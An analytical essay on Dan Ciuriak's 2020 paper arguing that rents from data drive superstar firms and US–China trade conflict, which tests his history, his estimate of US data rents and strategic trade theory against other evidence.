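# Dan Ciuriak's 2020 paper on economic rents and conflict in the data-driven economy

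## The paper, economic rent and the argument from history

*Economic Rents and the Contours of Conflict in the Data-Driven Economy* is a 2020 paper by the Canadian trade economist Dan Ciuriak. It is about the very large profits that some companies earn from data, and the conflicts that arise when companies, social groups and governments compete for them. Ciuriak is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. According to his Balsillie School profile, he spent 31 years in Canada's civil service and was deputy chief economist of the foreign affairs and trade department when he left in 2008. He first posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on 27 December 2019 and revised it in June 2020. CIGI published it that July as Paper No. 245.

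Ciuriak argues that each economic age has a productive asset that is both essential and scarce. Its owners collect unusually large profits, which economists call economic rents, and people and states fight over who will own it. Since about 2010 that asset has been data, and he calls the economy built on it the data-driven economy. Its rents sustain superstar firms, which dominate their industries, often worldwide, and take most of the profit. They also give governments a reason to back their own firms against foreign ones. He writes that these rents were "arguably" a major trigger, and perhaps the main one, of the now open conflict between the United States and China over trade and technology. In the same month that CIGI published the paper, he made a stronger claim with Ptashkina in *Technology Rents and the New Great Game* (2020), arguing that only technology offered a prize valuable enough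 to explain the scale and timing of the conflict.

### What economic rent is

Economic rent is the profit that an asset or firm earns beyond what its owner requires to keep it in its present use. The required amount includes a normal return on capital, so a profitable firm may collect no rent. If investors in a firm with 100 of capital could get 10 percent elsewhere at similar risk, the firm has to earn 10 a year to keep them. If it earns 25, the other 15 is rent. Ciuriak (2026) similarly defines rents as "supernormal profits above the cost of capital" in *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust*.

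In a competitive market the 15 would not last. Rivals would enter the business and push prices down until the firm earned roughly 10 again. Rent persists only where something keeps rivals out, such as a fixed supply of good land, a patent, or costs so high that only a very large firm can spread them over enough sales.

Rent also attracts conflict in a way that ordinary profit does not, because the firm would carry on with 10, so somebody else can take the 15 without halting production. A government can tax the rent, and an army can seize the asset that yields it. Gaffney (2025), in *Rent-Seeking and Global Conflict*, gives the example of William of Normandy, whose prize for conquering England was all of its land rent. Most of the population may have noticed little beyond a change in whom they paid, but the rent meant everything to the old and new lords, who made the decisions about war.

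### From land to data

In the abstract of his 2020 paper, Ciuriak describes each historical asset in a phrase or two. He identified most of the owners in *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer* (Ciuriak, 2025), where he set out what he called a historical template.

Ciuriak's history of economic rent begins with land. Within countries, landed families held it. Among states, the big continental powers of Eurasia had the advantage because they had the land and the population. Ciuriak draws on Adam Smith to explain the source of the rent. In farming, nature contributes to the harvest along with the labourer, so the harvest is worth more than the labour that went into it. In 2020 Ciuriak linked land to the feudal era's wars to acquire territory.

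The machinery of mass production then became the key asset, and the industrialists who owned the factories became dominant. Each extra labourer on a fixed plot of land adds less than the last, whereas a factory's cost per unit falls as output grows, at least up to a point. Britain industrialised first, which in Ciuriak's 2025 account is how a small island came to dominate much larger countries. At home, politics became a conflict between labour and capital. The 2020 paper links industrial machinery to "wars of mercantilist expansion". Mercantilism is the doctrine that a state grows rich by selling more abroad than it buys and by keeping colonial trade for itself. His 2025 example is the Opium Wars, in which Britain and other powers forced China to open its ports.

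Oil fits Ciuriak's sequence less well than the other assets. In the 2020 paper, he refers to the oil wars of the modern era, fuelled by resource rents. The owners of oil are mostly governments with deposits under their soil and the companies they license. But he leaves oil out of other versions of the sequence. In *The State Also Rises*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2020) compared data only with land, machinery and intellectual property, as he does in his lists from 2025 and 2026. Oil supports the claim that rents attract wars, but because it powered the industrial age and never had an age of its own, it adds little support for the claim that every age has its own essential asset.

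From about 1980, the rents went to companies, especially American ones, that owned intellectual property (patents, copyrights and brands). Ciuriak calls this period the knowledge-based economy. Wealth moved from factory towns to college towns. Ciuriak (2018), in *Digital Trade*, dates the start of the period to December 1980, when President Carter signed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities and small firms own patents on inventions made with federal money. Other countries, including China, followed in what he describes as a strategic arms race to accumulate intellectual property.

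Unlike the earlier conflicts, those of this age were fought by lawyers and trade officials. In 1989 the United States began publishing the Special 301 Report on other countries' protection of intellectual property, and used it as leverage. American negotiators wrote such protection into trade agreements with their neighbours and pressed for its inclusion in the 1995 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). By this point in the sequence, "conflict" covers both the conquest of a country and a dispute over the length of a patent.

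Data is the last asset on the 2020 paper's list. Platform companies in the United States and China hold the largest pools of it, which Ciuriak links to the trade and technology war and to disputes over digital services taxes, which are national taxes on the local revenue of large digital firms. He has since added "machine knowledge capital", his term for trained AI systems counted as productive capital. This is the asset of the generative AI period, from 2022 on, which he described in 2026 both as a new economic age and as a second phase of the data-driven one.

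### The smiling curve

A well-known diagram from business strategy illustrates the step from machinery to intellectual property. Stan Shih, the founder of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, introduced it in the early 1990s. The horizontal axis shows the stages of making a product, with research and design on the left, manufacturing in the middle, and branding, sales and service on the right. The vertical axis shows how much of the product's value each stage adds. The curve is high at both ends and low in the middle, and the argument is that the middle has dropped further since the 1970s.

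Ciuriak reads the curve as showing where rents are earned. Four days before he posted the paper on SSRN, he put the curve and "the Shifting Source of Rents" together in a slide heading in *On the Cusp of Change* (Ciuriak, 2019). His 2026 explanation is that fierce competition had wiped out factories' rents, while the law protected patents and designs at one end of the chain and brands at the other.

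Baldwin and Ito confirmed this shift in *The smile curve* using international input–output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from the others. They traced the value of each country's exports to the sectors that added it. Between 1995 and 2005, manufacturing's share of the value in Japanese exports fell from 68.2 to 64.7 percent, while the share of services rose from 30.9 to 34.0 percent. They found the same general pattern in almost all countries and industries, though there was little change in Indonesia and the Philippines.

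Value added is a poor measure of rent, though, because it includes wages. A design studio that pays its staff 90 and earns a normal return of 10 on its capital adds 100 of value but collects no rent. "Services" also includes transport and wholesale trade, which have little to do with patents or brands. The curve may even flip for profitability. Shen, Deng and Tang (2021) argue that the middle of the chain can be the most profitable part if firms from developing economies get high productivity from their workers and don't face high entry costs. So the curve is decent evidence that value creation has moved away from the factory floor, but showing that the rents moved with it would require profit figures.

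### The postwar exception

Ciuriak's view of trade rules depends on his account of the postwar decades as a calm period. The blog post *The pace of innovation in the data-driven economy* (2020) reprints his argument from the paper's conclusion. He writes that rules are an efficient way to regulate trade when markets are competitive, as they were, "perhaps unusually and fortuitously", in the postwar decades. Economies then briefly had constant returns to scale, and labour took a constant share of national income. Once countries compete for international rents, he argues, power overrides the rules.

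Constant returns to scale means that doubling all inputs doubles output. A large producer then has no cost advantage over a small one, so many firms can compete and little rent remains. In 2026 Ciuriak explained how industry reached this state. Every product has a minimum efficient scale, the output at which cost per unit stops falling. If that scale is one million units a year and the world buys 1.5 million, there is room for only one efficient producer, which can charge a monopoly price. If the world buys 50 million, there is room for fifty. Falling tariffs and cheaper transport after the war turned national markets into global ones, which were large enough to support many efficient producers of most products.

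The mechanism is plausible, but the authority Ciuriak cites for it is weaker. In his 2025 and 2026 papers, he attributes both constant returns and the constant labour share to the "Kaldor facts", regularities of economic growth that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961. The list, as given by Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, includes a trendless capital share, which implies a trendless labour share. It does not include constant returns to scale. Skidelsky (2017) recounts in *Stylised Facts* that Kaldor believed something close to the opposite, that manufacturing drove growth because it had *increasing* returns. Kaldor may have been wrong about that. Chandra and Sandilands, in *Nicholas Kaldor, Increasing Returns and Verdoorn's Law*, call the evidence for Verdoorn's law, on which he relied, "at best mixed". Even so, Ciuriak needs other support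 for his claim that postwar industry had constant returns.

The claim of a steady labour share is better supported, though the share was not quite as steady as the 2020 wording implies. In his June 2025 paper, Ciuriak describes capital's share before 1980 as "stable or falling for decades", and a falling capital share means a rising one for labour. Capital's share then rose after 1980. Ciuriak (2025), in *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, puts the net operating surplus of the US economy, a broad measure of profit, at 20.2 percent of GDP in 1980 and 25 percent in 2023. That figure includes the ordinary return on capital, so the rise may not all be rent.

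Trade in those decades may also have been orderly for another reason. The United States dominated the non-communist world and wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to keep to rules whatever the returns to scale in steel or cars. The dates also fit Ciuriak's argument poorly. The WTO, the most ambitious set of trade rules so far, opened in 1995, some fifteen years into an age of large intellectual property rents. His 2018 paper offers a partial answer, that countries rich in intellectual property used trade agreements to capture rents. That may well be right, but if so, large rents and strong rules can coexist.

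### How well the history fits

The pairing of machinery with mercantilist war is the weakest. England and the Dutch Republic began fighting over trade in 1652, and the Seven Years' War, which settled much of the colonial contest between Britain and France, ended in 1763. Both were before Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Ciuriak's 2025 account names Calcutta and Bombay as the keys to India, and the English held both by 1690. The Opium Wars of 1839 to 1860 do fall in the machine age, although they were named after a crop. The broader idea that rents attract wars could still hold if the earlier wars were about rents from sugar, spices and trading monopolies, but those wars would not match the age and asset they are paired with.

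Many wars had other causes, including religion, dynastic succession and nationalism. In June 2025, Ciuriak himself traced Russia's invasion of Ukraine to Vladimir Putin's long-held resentments. In that account, data is a tool for dividing Western societies, and nobody is fighting for the rents it yields. Even the link between oil rents and conflict, which looks like the easiest case, is disputed. Di John's *Mineral resource abundance and violent political conflict* critically examines the "rentier state" argument, which holds that rulers who live off mineral income owe their citizens little and turn to predation and violence. In that argument, rent leads to violence through the way a state governs, and not only through competition for the oil.

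In the June 2020 abstract, Ciuriak aligned conflict with "the contest over rents", but in the version CIGI published a month later, the contest is over control of an age's most valuable productive assets. The later wording is easier to defend but gives weaker support to an argument about rents, because a state may fight for an asset with no thought of profit. Land also supplied soldiers, and oil also fuelled tanks.

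The argument is also vulnerable to hindsight, because someone who already knows what people fought over can usually find a sense in which it was the essential asset of the time. A fair test would first identify the asset by measuring which one earned the most rent, and then count the wars that fit and the wars that don't. Ciuriak does not claim to have done this. "While history allows many narratives to be spun", he writes, the contours of conflict "can be seen as aligned" with his own. Such a test is even harder because the ages have become shorter. The age of land lasted millennia, that of intellectual property about thirty years, and that of data about twelve, if generative AI really did open a new age in 2022. In *Data as a Contested Economic Resource* he goes further and argues that data has no good historical analogue as an essential capital asset, which limits how much can be learned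 about it from the older cases.

The argument from history is still useful as a hunch. When a new asset starts to yield large rents, it makes sense to expect its owners to defend them and governments to try to capture them for their own countries, and to look for evidence of both. But the older wars cannot show that this caused the conflict between Washington and Beijing. Establishing that would require evidence that the rents from data are large and hard to compete away, and that both governments acted with those rents in mind.

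## How data produces concentrated profits

Ciuriak writes in the 2020 paper that American champions capture "the vast bulk" of consumer-facing markets outside China, in a passage that the blog post *Data driven economies, conflicts and international trade regulation* (2020) reproduces. In earlier and later papers, he explains more fully how data leads to such dominance, naming four features of data markets: economies of scale, economies of scope, network effects and information asymmetry. Each can weaken competition, and in his view together they make these markets winner-take-most, so that a small lead grows into most of the sales and profit.

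### The four features

Economies of scale arise because a data business is expensive to set up but cheap to expand. Ciuriak (2018), in *The Economics of Data*, notes that a firm pays heavily to capture, assemble and process data, but adding more data costs little beyond storage. Much of the data is "data exhaust", a by-product of what people do online. Suppose a service costs $1 billion a year to run, however many people use it. That is $100 per user with 10 million users, but $1 per user with a billion. A newcomer has to survive the higher cost per user until it grows.

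Ciuriak suspects that data becomes profitable only at an enormous scale. According to figures he uses from Allen, Gu and Macdonald, investment in data added 0.35 percentage points to labour productivity growth in the United States from 2000 to 2019, 0.22 in Europe and 0.06 in Canada. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, contributed 0.35 points in the United States but was slightly negative in Europe and Canada. In June 2025 Ciuriak inferred that Europeans and Canadians had spent money on data without reaching the scale needed to profit from it, though he added, "That is not proof". Europe's debt crisis in those years is another possible explanation for its weak productivity growth.

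Economies of scope come from combining different kinds of data. Ciuriak's example is a visitor to Barcelona who searches for restaurants at dinner time. Google can combine the search with the visitor's location and past searches for sushi to suggest a sushi restaurant nearby. Doubling the kinds of data from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, although the gain is smaller than that increase because most pairs are of no use to a seller.

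Network effects make a service more valuable as more people join. Many platforms serve two groups, users and advertisers. Users pay nothing, but their attention attracts advertisers, whose money pays for improvements that attract more users. Such a market can "tip" towards a single firm.

Ciuriak calls the fourth feature, information asymmetry, the "original sin" of the data-driven economy. A firm with enough computing power can make sense of data sets too large for people to understand unaided, so it knows things that its customers and smaller rivals do not. He compares this advantage to an industrial-strength "sixth sense".

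One way firms can profit from data is by using it to set prices. Suppose three passengers would pay at most $30, $20 and $10 for a ride that costs $8 to provide. If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at $20, selling two rides for a total profit of $24. If it knows each passenger's limit, it can charge each of them that amount and make $36. The first passenger, who would have saved $10 under the single price, now saves nothing. Ciuriak gives Uber as an example of this business model, although perfect knowledge of every customer's limit is an extreme case.

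He also considers the asymmetry "irreducible". Markets often develop remedies for missing information, as when a used-car buyer pays a mechanic to inspect the car, but he sees no equivalent for big data. His own July 2025 paper contains a partial counterexample. He writes there that German regulators require dominant insurers to share their risk data with competitors, so regulation can narrow the gap between firms even where the market does not.

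### The feedback loop

In January 2026 Ciuriak combined these features into a loop he calls the "data Matthew Principle", after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. A firm with more data can train better AI models. Better models make its service more useful, which attracts more users, who generate more data. He says this loop drives "runaway market concentration".

How far a data advantage grows depends on how strongly more data attracts users and how much data those users generate. Suppose 10 percent more data improves a service enough to attract 2 percent more users, who generate 2 percent more data. The next round adds 0.4 percent, the one after that 0.08 percent, and the total gain in data levels off at 12.5 percent. That is a useful advantage, but rivals could still compete. For the lead to keep growing, 10 percent more data would have to attract at least 10 percent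 more users in every round.

The best-known evidence on whether more data improves quality is *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov, Hortaçsu and Suzuki, 2019), which studied Amazon's forecasts of product sales. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but with diminishing returns. Having more products in the same category made almost no difference. This is a problem for Ciuriak's argument, because a retailer's size shows up largely in the number of products it sells. But Amazon's forecasting also seemed to improve over time for reasons other than the amount of data. A big company can afford better forecasters, so scale can be an advantage even when additional data isn't.

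Other uses of data seem to have more room to improve. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports tests on 11 public data sets, with samples from 100,000 to 100 million interactions between users and items. The quality of the top ten recommendations usually kept rising with more data, with no clear point at which it stopped. But returns can diminish even while quality keeps rising. If quality rises by the same amount each time the data grows tenfold, the second step takes ten times as many new interactions as the first. The evidence therefore gives some support to Ciuriak's idea that the largest firm stays ahead, but much less to the idea that its lead keeps widening.

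The link between better quality and more users looks even weaker in web search, where the loop should be easiest to find. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with users of Google and Microsoft's Bing. Google users who were paid to try Bing thought better of it afterwards, and many chose to keep it. Others stayed only because they weren't paying attention. In a summary for the online publication ProMarket, the researchers estimate that about a third of users never think about which search engine they prefer. Their model suggests that removing mistaken beliefs, inattention and the hassle of switching would double Bing's market share.

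In the 2025 version of the study, Allcott and colleagues also tested the effect of data more directly, using Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much extra data would improve Bing's results. They concluded that giving Microsoft Google's records of searches and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. Google may well earn large rents from search, but on this evidence much of its hold on users comes from habit and from being the default.

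### Why data is not like oil

Data, unlike oil, is non-rival, the economists' term for a good that one company can use without leaving less for others. Google and OpenAI, for instance, both trained language models on much of the public internet.

Ownership of data is unclear. When someone buys a pair of shoes online, the buyer, the shop, the card company, two banks and a telecommunications firm may all hold a record of the purchase, but none of them can claim to own the fact that it happened. Firms also get most data without buying it, so there is no invoice or market price. A single record is worth almost nothing because the value lies in patterns across millions of them.

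Rent requires scarcity, and Ciuriak argues that data can be scarce, even though nobody owns it and many firms can use it at once, because each company keeps its own collection to itself. The facts in those collections may still be available to many. He compares the biggest collections to "dark pools", private venues where investors trade shares out of public view. Trade secret law helps companies keep their collections closed. The United States and the European Union both strengthened this protection in 2016, and China followed in 2018.

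So the scarce asset is a large private collection of data that rivals cannot rebuild, and much of the world's data is not like that. Google earned no special rent over OpenAI from the public web, since both could read it. Google's record of what billions of people searched for and clicked on is closer to a scarce asset, although the search experiment suggests that even this may be worth less to a rival than Ciuriak's account implies.

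### The $610 billion estimate

In July 2025, Ciuriak estimated that data rents in the United States came to $610 billion in 2023, or 2.2 percent of GDP. He calls this a "back-of-the-envelope guess". He starts from the rise in profits, subtracts what he credits to intellectual property, and assigns the rest to data.

Ciuriak starts with the rise in the net operating surplus from 20.2 percent of GDP in 1980 to 25 percent in 2023. He attributes the gain before 2010 to intellectual property. To estimate how much of that gain lasted, he looks at what foreigners pay American owners for the use of patents, copyrights and similar property. These receipts rose by 0.38 percent of GDP between 1980 and 2010, then fell by 0.15 percent of GDP by 2023. He assumes that domestic profits from intellectual property shrank in the same proportion.

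Ciuriak writes in the main text that the receipts lost "close to four-fifths" of their earlier gain, but in the appendix he puts the loss at about 38 percent. Dividing 0.15 by 0.38 gives 39 percent, so the appendix is right to within rounding and the main text gives about double the correct figure.

The mistake does not seem to have reached the final figure. Let P be the rise in the profit share before 2010, in percentage points, and let s be the fraction of it that intellectual property later lost. Then the method appears to be:

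data rents = 4.8 − (1 − s) × P

If s is 0.38, the formula gives 2.2 percent of GDP when P is about 4.2, which would mean the profit share was about 24.4 percent in 2010. If s is 0.8, the formula gives at least 3.8 percent of GDP, or more than $1 trillion, unless the profit share fell after 2010.

On this reconstruction, profits rose by only about 0.6 points of GDP in the data-driven period. Ciuriak reassigns the other 1.6 points of his estimate from intellectual property to data because foreign receipts from intellectual property fell. He warns that tax avoidance caused part of that decline, since American multinationals moved their intellectual property to havens such as Ireland, which then received the payments. If tax avoidance explained the whole decline, the estimate would fall to roughly $170 billion.

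He also concedes that some of the profits he credits to data probably came from algorithms. But the method would miss any rents that data-rich firms took from other companies, because those would not raise total profits.

Another figure in the appendix cannot be right. Ciuriak says US corporate profits grew by almost $5.2 trillion between 1980 and 2010, which would be more than a third of the entire $15 trillion or so US economy in 2010. He offers the comparison as background, so the error may not affect the result, but it is another reason to treat the calculation as rough.

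Ciuriak then turns the annual rents into an asset value. An asset that pays $610 billion a year forever is worth $6.1 trillion ($610 billion divided by 0.10) to an investor who requires a 10 percent return. At 5 percent, the value doubles to $12.2 trillion. Both values assume that the rents last. If the rents shrank by 10 percent a year as data went stale or rivals caught up, the divisor at a 10 percent return would be 0.20, and the asset would be worth about $3 trillion.

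Ciuriak's estimate provides little evidence of how concentrated the rents are, because he assumes, by an "80–20 rule", that five companies collect 80 percent of the returns to data. From this he infers that data rents make up nearly half of those companies' value.

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, used a different method and estimated the aggregate value of data at about 1.5 percent of GDP. They measured the volume of firms' data by how well the firms forecast their own revenue, and allowed for data losing value over time. Their estimate covers things that Ciuriak's does not, including the free services that people receive in exchange for their data, so it doesn't confirm his 2.2 percent. It does suggest that the value of data is a small share of the economy, though still hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

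### Other explanations for superstar firms

Attributing the residual to data makes sense only if nothing else raised profits, and several other factors could have. The timing is also a problem. Ciuriak's 2018 essay, *The Economics of Data*, cites figures for 893 American industries, in which the four largest firms' average share of revenue rose from 26 to 32 percent between 1997 and 2012. Nearly all of that rise came before the data-driven economy, which he dates from about 2010.

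Ciuriak rightly cites *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that superstar firms exist, but the paper's explanation for them gives no special role to data. Autor and his colleagues studied American industries from 1982 to 2012. They found that labour's share of income fell most where sales became most concentrated, mainly because business moved to firms that already spent relatively little of their revenue on wages. They suggest that globalisation and the internet made it easier to compare sellers, so customers became more sensitive to price and quality and the most productive firms won more of the market.

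The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, takes a more favourable view of the winners. Its *Monopoly Myths* (2021) argues that a few firms grew because they had become much more innovative, and that market power generally did not explain their success. But a firm can win its position by being better and then collect rent because nobody can catch up.

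Ciuriak acknowledges another possible explanation, which is that superstar firms profited from investing heavily in staff training, management practices and custom software, which some economists call "digital capital". He accepts that these investments earned a return but says that the major part "must be attributed to the scarce asset, data". He does not support this claim with measurements, although the $610 billion figure depends on it. A skilled organisation may be as scarce and as hard to copy as a large data set.

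### Trained AI and the profits of 2026

Ciuriak (2019), in *The Data-driven Economy*, contrasts robots, which are expensive to build and ship, with machine knowledge capital, or trained AI. The first highly capable AI in a field may also be expensive to create, but its owner can then copy it at almost no cost and distribute it worldwide. He expected this to let owners capture income that now goes to skilled workers. For example, the owner of a system that can do an accountant's work could run a million copies and collect the fees.

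Low copying costs produce rent only if the owner can keep rivals away. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training equally good models, and answering a question costs either of them one cent. A monopolist might charge ten cents, but two sellers can undercut each other until the price approaches one cent, and neither gets its billion back. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this pressure, and Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have released strong ones. A company that keeps its model private can charge more than the price of running an open one only if its own is better or more convenient.

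Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it is expensive because every answer uses chips and electricity. Much of what AI companies spend becomes profit for their suppliers. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies rely on, had reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The quarters are a year apart and the profit measures differ, but those differences don't explain such a large gap.

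Nvidia's rents come from chip design, software and access to scarce manufacturing capacity. Data creates demand for the chips but doesn't keep Nvidia's rivals out. In his January 2026 paper, Ciuriak describes the other dominant suppliers, including TSMC in advanced chip production and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In June 2025 he argued that generative AI shifted the advantage from countries with large populations, which generate data, to those with energy and capital. That argument fits the profits of 2026 better than a theory that treats data as the one essential asset. His original account still fits the older platforms fairly well, since Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising targeted with their users' data.

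In January 2026, Ciuriak saw some reason to hope that AI would spread the gains more widely. Firms of any size could rent AI tools through the cloud or buy affordable workstations from Nvidia, much as small firms had bought personal computers in the 1980s. But he found that economic power had not spread with the tools. Control of large-scale training data, frontier models, computing infrastructure and the channels for reaching users remained "highly concentrated".

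Ciuriak is probably right about control, but a company can have control without making a profit, as OpenAI's losses show. Its investors may be paying now for a position that will earn rents later, or competition may pass most of the benefit to customers and chip makers. The first possibility is consistent with the 2020 paper, which describes the rents as "prospectively at play". Governments, like investors, can compete for future profits.

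## How the contest for profits becomes conflict between states

In the early 1980s, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes make its country richer by helping a domestic firm take rents from a foreign one. Economists call such help strategic trade policy. Ciuriak builds on this theory in a policy brief for CIGI. He cites Brander and Spencer's 1985 paper and argues that the features of data markets that concentrate profit also give countries "powerful incentives" to intervene.

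Spencer and Brander (2008) explain that "strategic" in *strategic trade policy* refers to firms whose profits depend on each other's decisions, not to military importance. The two meanings are easy to confuse in the conflict between the United States and China, because industries such as chips and telecommunications are strategic in both senses.

### How a small subsidy can win a large rent

The best-known illustration is in Krugman's *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987). Boeing and Airbus can each build a new 150-seat aircraft, and all the buyers are in other countries. The market has room for only one producer, so if both firms enter, each loses 5. A firm that enters alone earns 100 above the normal return on capital, so the whole 100 is rent. Boeing has a head start and commits first, which keeps Airbus out.

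Europe can reverse this result by promising Airbus 10 if it builds the plane, whatever Boeing does.

| Who enters | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit without a subsidy | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Boeing only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Airbus only | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the subsidy, Airbus makes money even if Boeing enters too, so it will build the plane. Boeing would now lose 5 if it entered, so it stays out and earns nothing. Airbus collects 110, including 10 from European taxpayers. The other 100 is rent that would have gone to the United States. This works only if Europe promises the subsidy before Boeing commits and Boeing believes the promise.

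If Washington also promises Boeing 10, both firms enter. Each makes 5 after receiving 10 from its government, so each country is 5 worse off than if it had stayed out. A government that stops subsidizing saves 5 but leaves the rent of 100 to its rival, so each has a reason to keep going and hope that the other stops first.

Spencer and Brander use different numbers for a market with room for two. Without subsidies, each country earns 25. If only one subsidises, it earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. Each government therefore does better by subsidising, whether the other doesn't (35 rather than 25) or does (10 rather than 5). Yet both then earn 10 when they could have earned 25. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer and Brander see it as a reason for trade agreements that restrict such policies.

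Ciuriak's winner-take-most markets resemble Krugman's example, in which a government that is sure its rival will never give up should save its money and leave. In such a market, rents can sustain a long conflict only while both sides expect to win. But if the world splits into an American and a Chinese market, each with room for some foreign sales, the contest would be closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and rents alone could keep the conflict going.

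Whether a subsidy is the right policy depends on how firms compete. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, a subsidy helps the domestic firm expand, and its foreign rival cuts back. If they compete on price, the subsidised firm charges less, its rival follows, and foreign buyers get most of the benefit. Eaton and Grossman found in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) that a government should generally tax its exporter in that case. The tax raises the exporter's price, which lets the foreign firm charge more too, and the exporting country gains.

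AI companies compete on both quantity and price. Those that build data centres years before they need them are competing on quantity, while those that sell access to similar models are competing largely on price. Subsidising the companies that sell access might mainly make AI cheaper for foreigners.

Krugman had other doubts about putting the theory into practice. New firms might enter and compete away the rents, and interest groups might capture the subsidies. He gave the example of telecommunications equipment in Europe, where governments bought from their own national suppliers and no country reached an efficient scale. These are good reasons for a government not to follow the theory. They weaken Ciuriak's argument less, because he uses the theory to explain what governments do, and governments can fight over rents even when they have misjudged their chances of getting them.

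### The two contests

Ciuriak describes two contests for data rents. The first is over consumer platforms such as search engines and social networks. In a passage from the 2020 paper reproduced in *Data driven economies, conflicts and international trade regulation*, he writes that China developed separately behind its "Great Firewall", which blocks many foreign websites. The contest in these markets is therefore mainly between the United States and the rest of the world, which "captures little".

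Countries without large platforms can try to get some of the rent by regulating or taxing American ones. The US government has responded with trade threats. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025), European allies risk tariffs for enforcing digital regulations, and Britain and Brazil risk them over digital services taxes.

The second contest is between the United States and China, over underlying technologies such as AI and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Ciuriak (2023), in *Optimizing North American supply chains in critical technologies*, attributes the contest's timing to when the two countries entered each economic age. China joined the knowledge-based economy about 30 years after the United States and never caught up in foreign income from intellectual property. In 2021 it received less than $12 billion, compared with $124 billion for the United States.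 But the two countries entered the data-driven economy at about the same time, and China's size gave it an advantage. In 2022 its mobile networks carried about 26 exabytes (26 billion gigabytes) of data a month, compared with 6 exabytes in North America.

Those traffic figures exaggerate China's advantage, since much mobile traffic is video, which uses a lot of capacity but reveals little about the viewer. The argument about timing doesn't depend on them, though. Ciuriak dates the start of the technology war proper to 2018, when the United States reacted to the Chinese company Huawei's progress in 5G. In another article, he describes relations as deteriorating into "all-out economic war" under Presidents Trump and Biden.

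### Hostile at home, protective abroad

In the 2020 paper, Ciuriak also identifies a split in American politics between populists at home, who oppose the technology giants, and American interests abroad, which align with them. He thought this would make an international agreement harder to reach.

Strategic trade policy helps to explain why an American politician could want to break up Google at home but defend it in France without being inconsistent. The rent Google earns from an American advertiser moves money from one American to another, while the rent it earns from a French advertiser moves money from France to the United States.

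Events soon supported the domestic part of this account. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, three months after CIGI published the paper, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The Niskanen Center's *Taming Big Tech* describes an "avalanche" of personal-injury claims against social media companies, as well as lawsuits by state attorneys general.

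But the federal government has since moved closer to the companies. Crooked Timber's *"Reciprocal" Digital Sovereignity*, a post on an academic blog, cites growing evidence of "an outright alliance" between the two. Its example is an attempt to use a large federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, which seems to have failed because Republican governors objected. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* argues that populists and platforms are finding common ground in their dislike of institutions that slow them down.

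Another explanation, from Ciuriak (2026), is that technology companies need to spend only a small fraction of their rents on lobbying to get the regulation they want. The split he saw in 2020 is now partly between the federal government and US states. American protection of the companies abroad has, if anything, grown stronger.

### Other explanations for the trade war

Ciuriak's 2020 paper allows for causes of conflict other than rents, much more than the paper he wrote with Ptashkina that July, which attributes the conflict to technology alone. The main alternative explanations are lost manufacturing jobs, trade deficits, military security and the American fear of being overtaken.

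The best evidence for the technology explanation is the report on which the United States based its first tariffs aimed specifically at China. In that report, published in March 2018 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative accused China of pressing foreign companies to hand over technology in return for market access, directing the purchase of foreign technology firms, and hacking into commercial networks. According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), the report singled out "Made in China 2025", a plan to develop ten strategic industries. That summer, the United States imposed 25 percent tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods.

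So the report is good evidence of a contest over technology but weaker evidence of one over data. The ten industries included ships, railway equipment and farm machinery, and many of the complaints were about patents and trade secrets. In Ciuriak's scheme, these are mostly sources of rent in the earlier, knowledge-based economy.

Other tariffs don't fit either kind of rent. In March 2018 Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, and he soon extended them to allies including Canada and the European Union. Steel has many producers and usually earns thin profits, but it matters greatly in the politics of industrial towns. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The deal also covered intellectual property and technology transfer, but the purchase target fits Trump's aim of reducing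 the trade deficit.

The broad tariffs of April 2025 are even harder to explain by data rents. For each country, the administration divided the US goods deficit by US goods imports and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10 percent. The deficit with China was $295 billion and imports were $439 billion, or 67 percent, which was halved to give the 34 percent tariff Trump announced. Lesotho, a small African exporter of clothing and diamonds, got 50 percent. The formula ignored services, which include much of what American technology companies earn abroad. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, but the formula still shows that the administration was trying to correct goods deficits.

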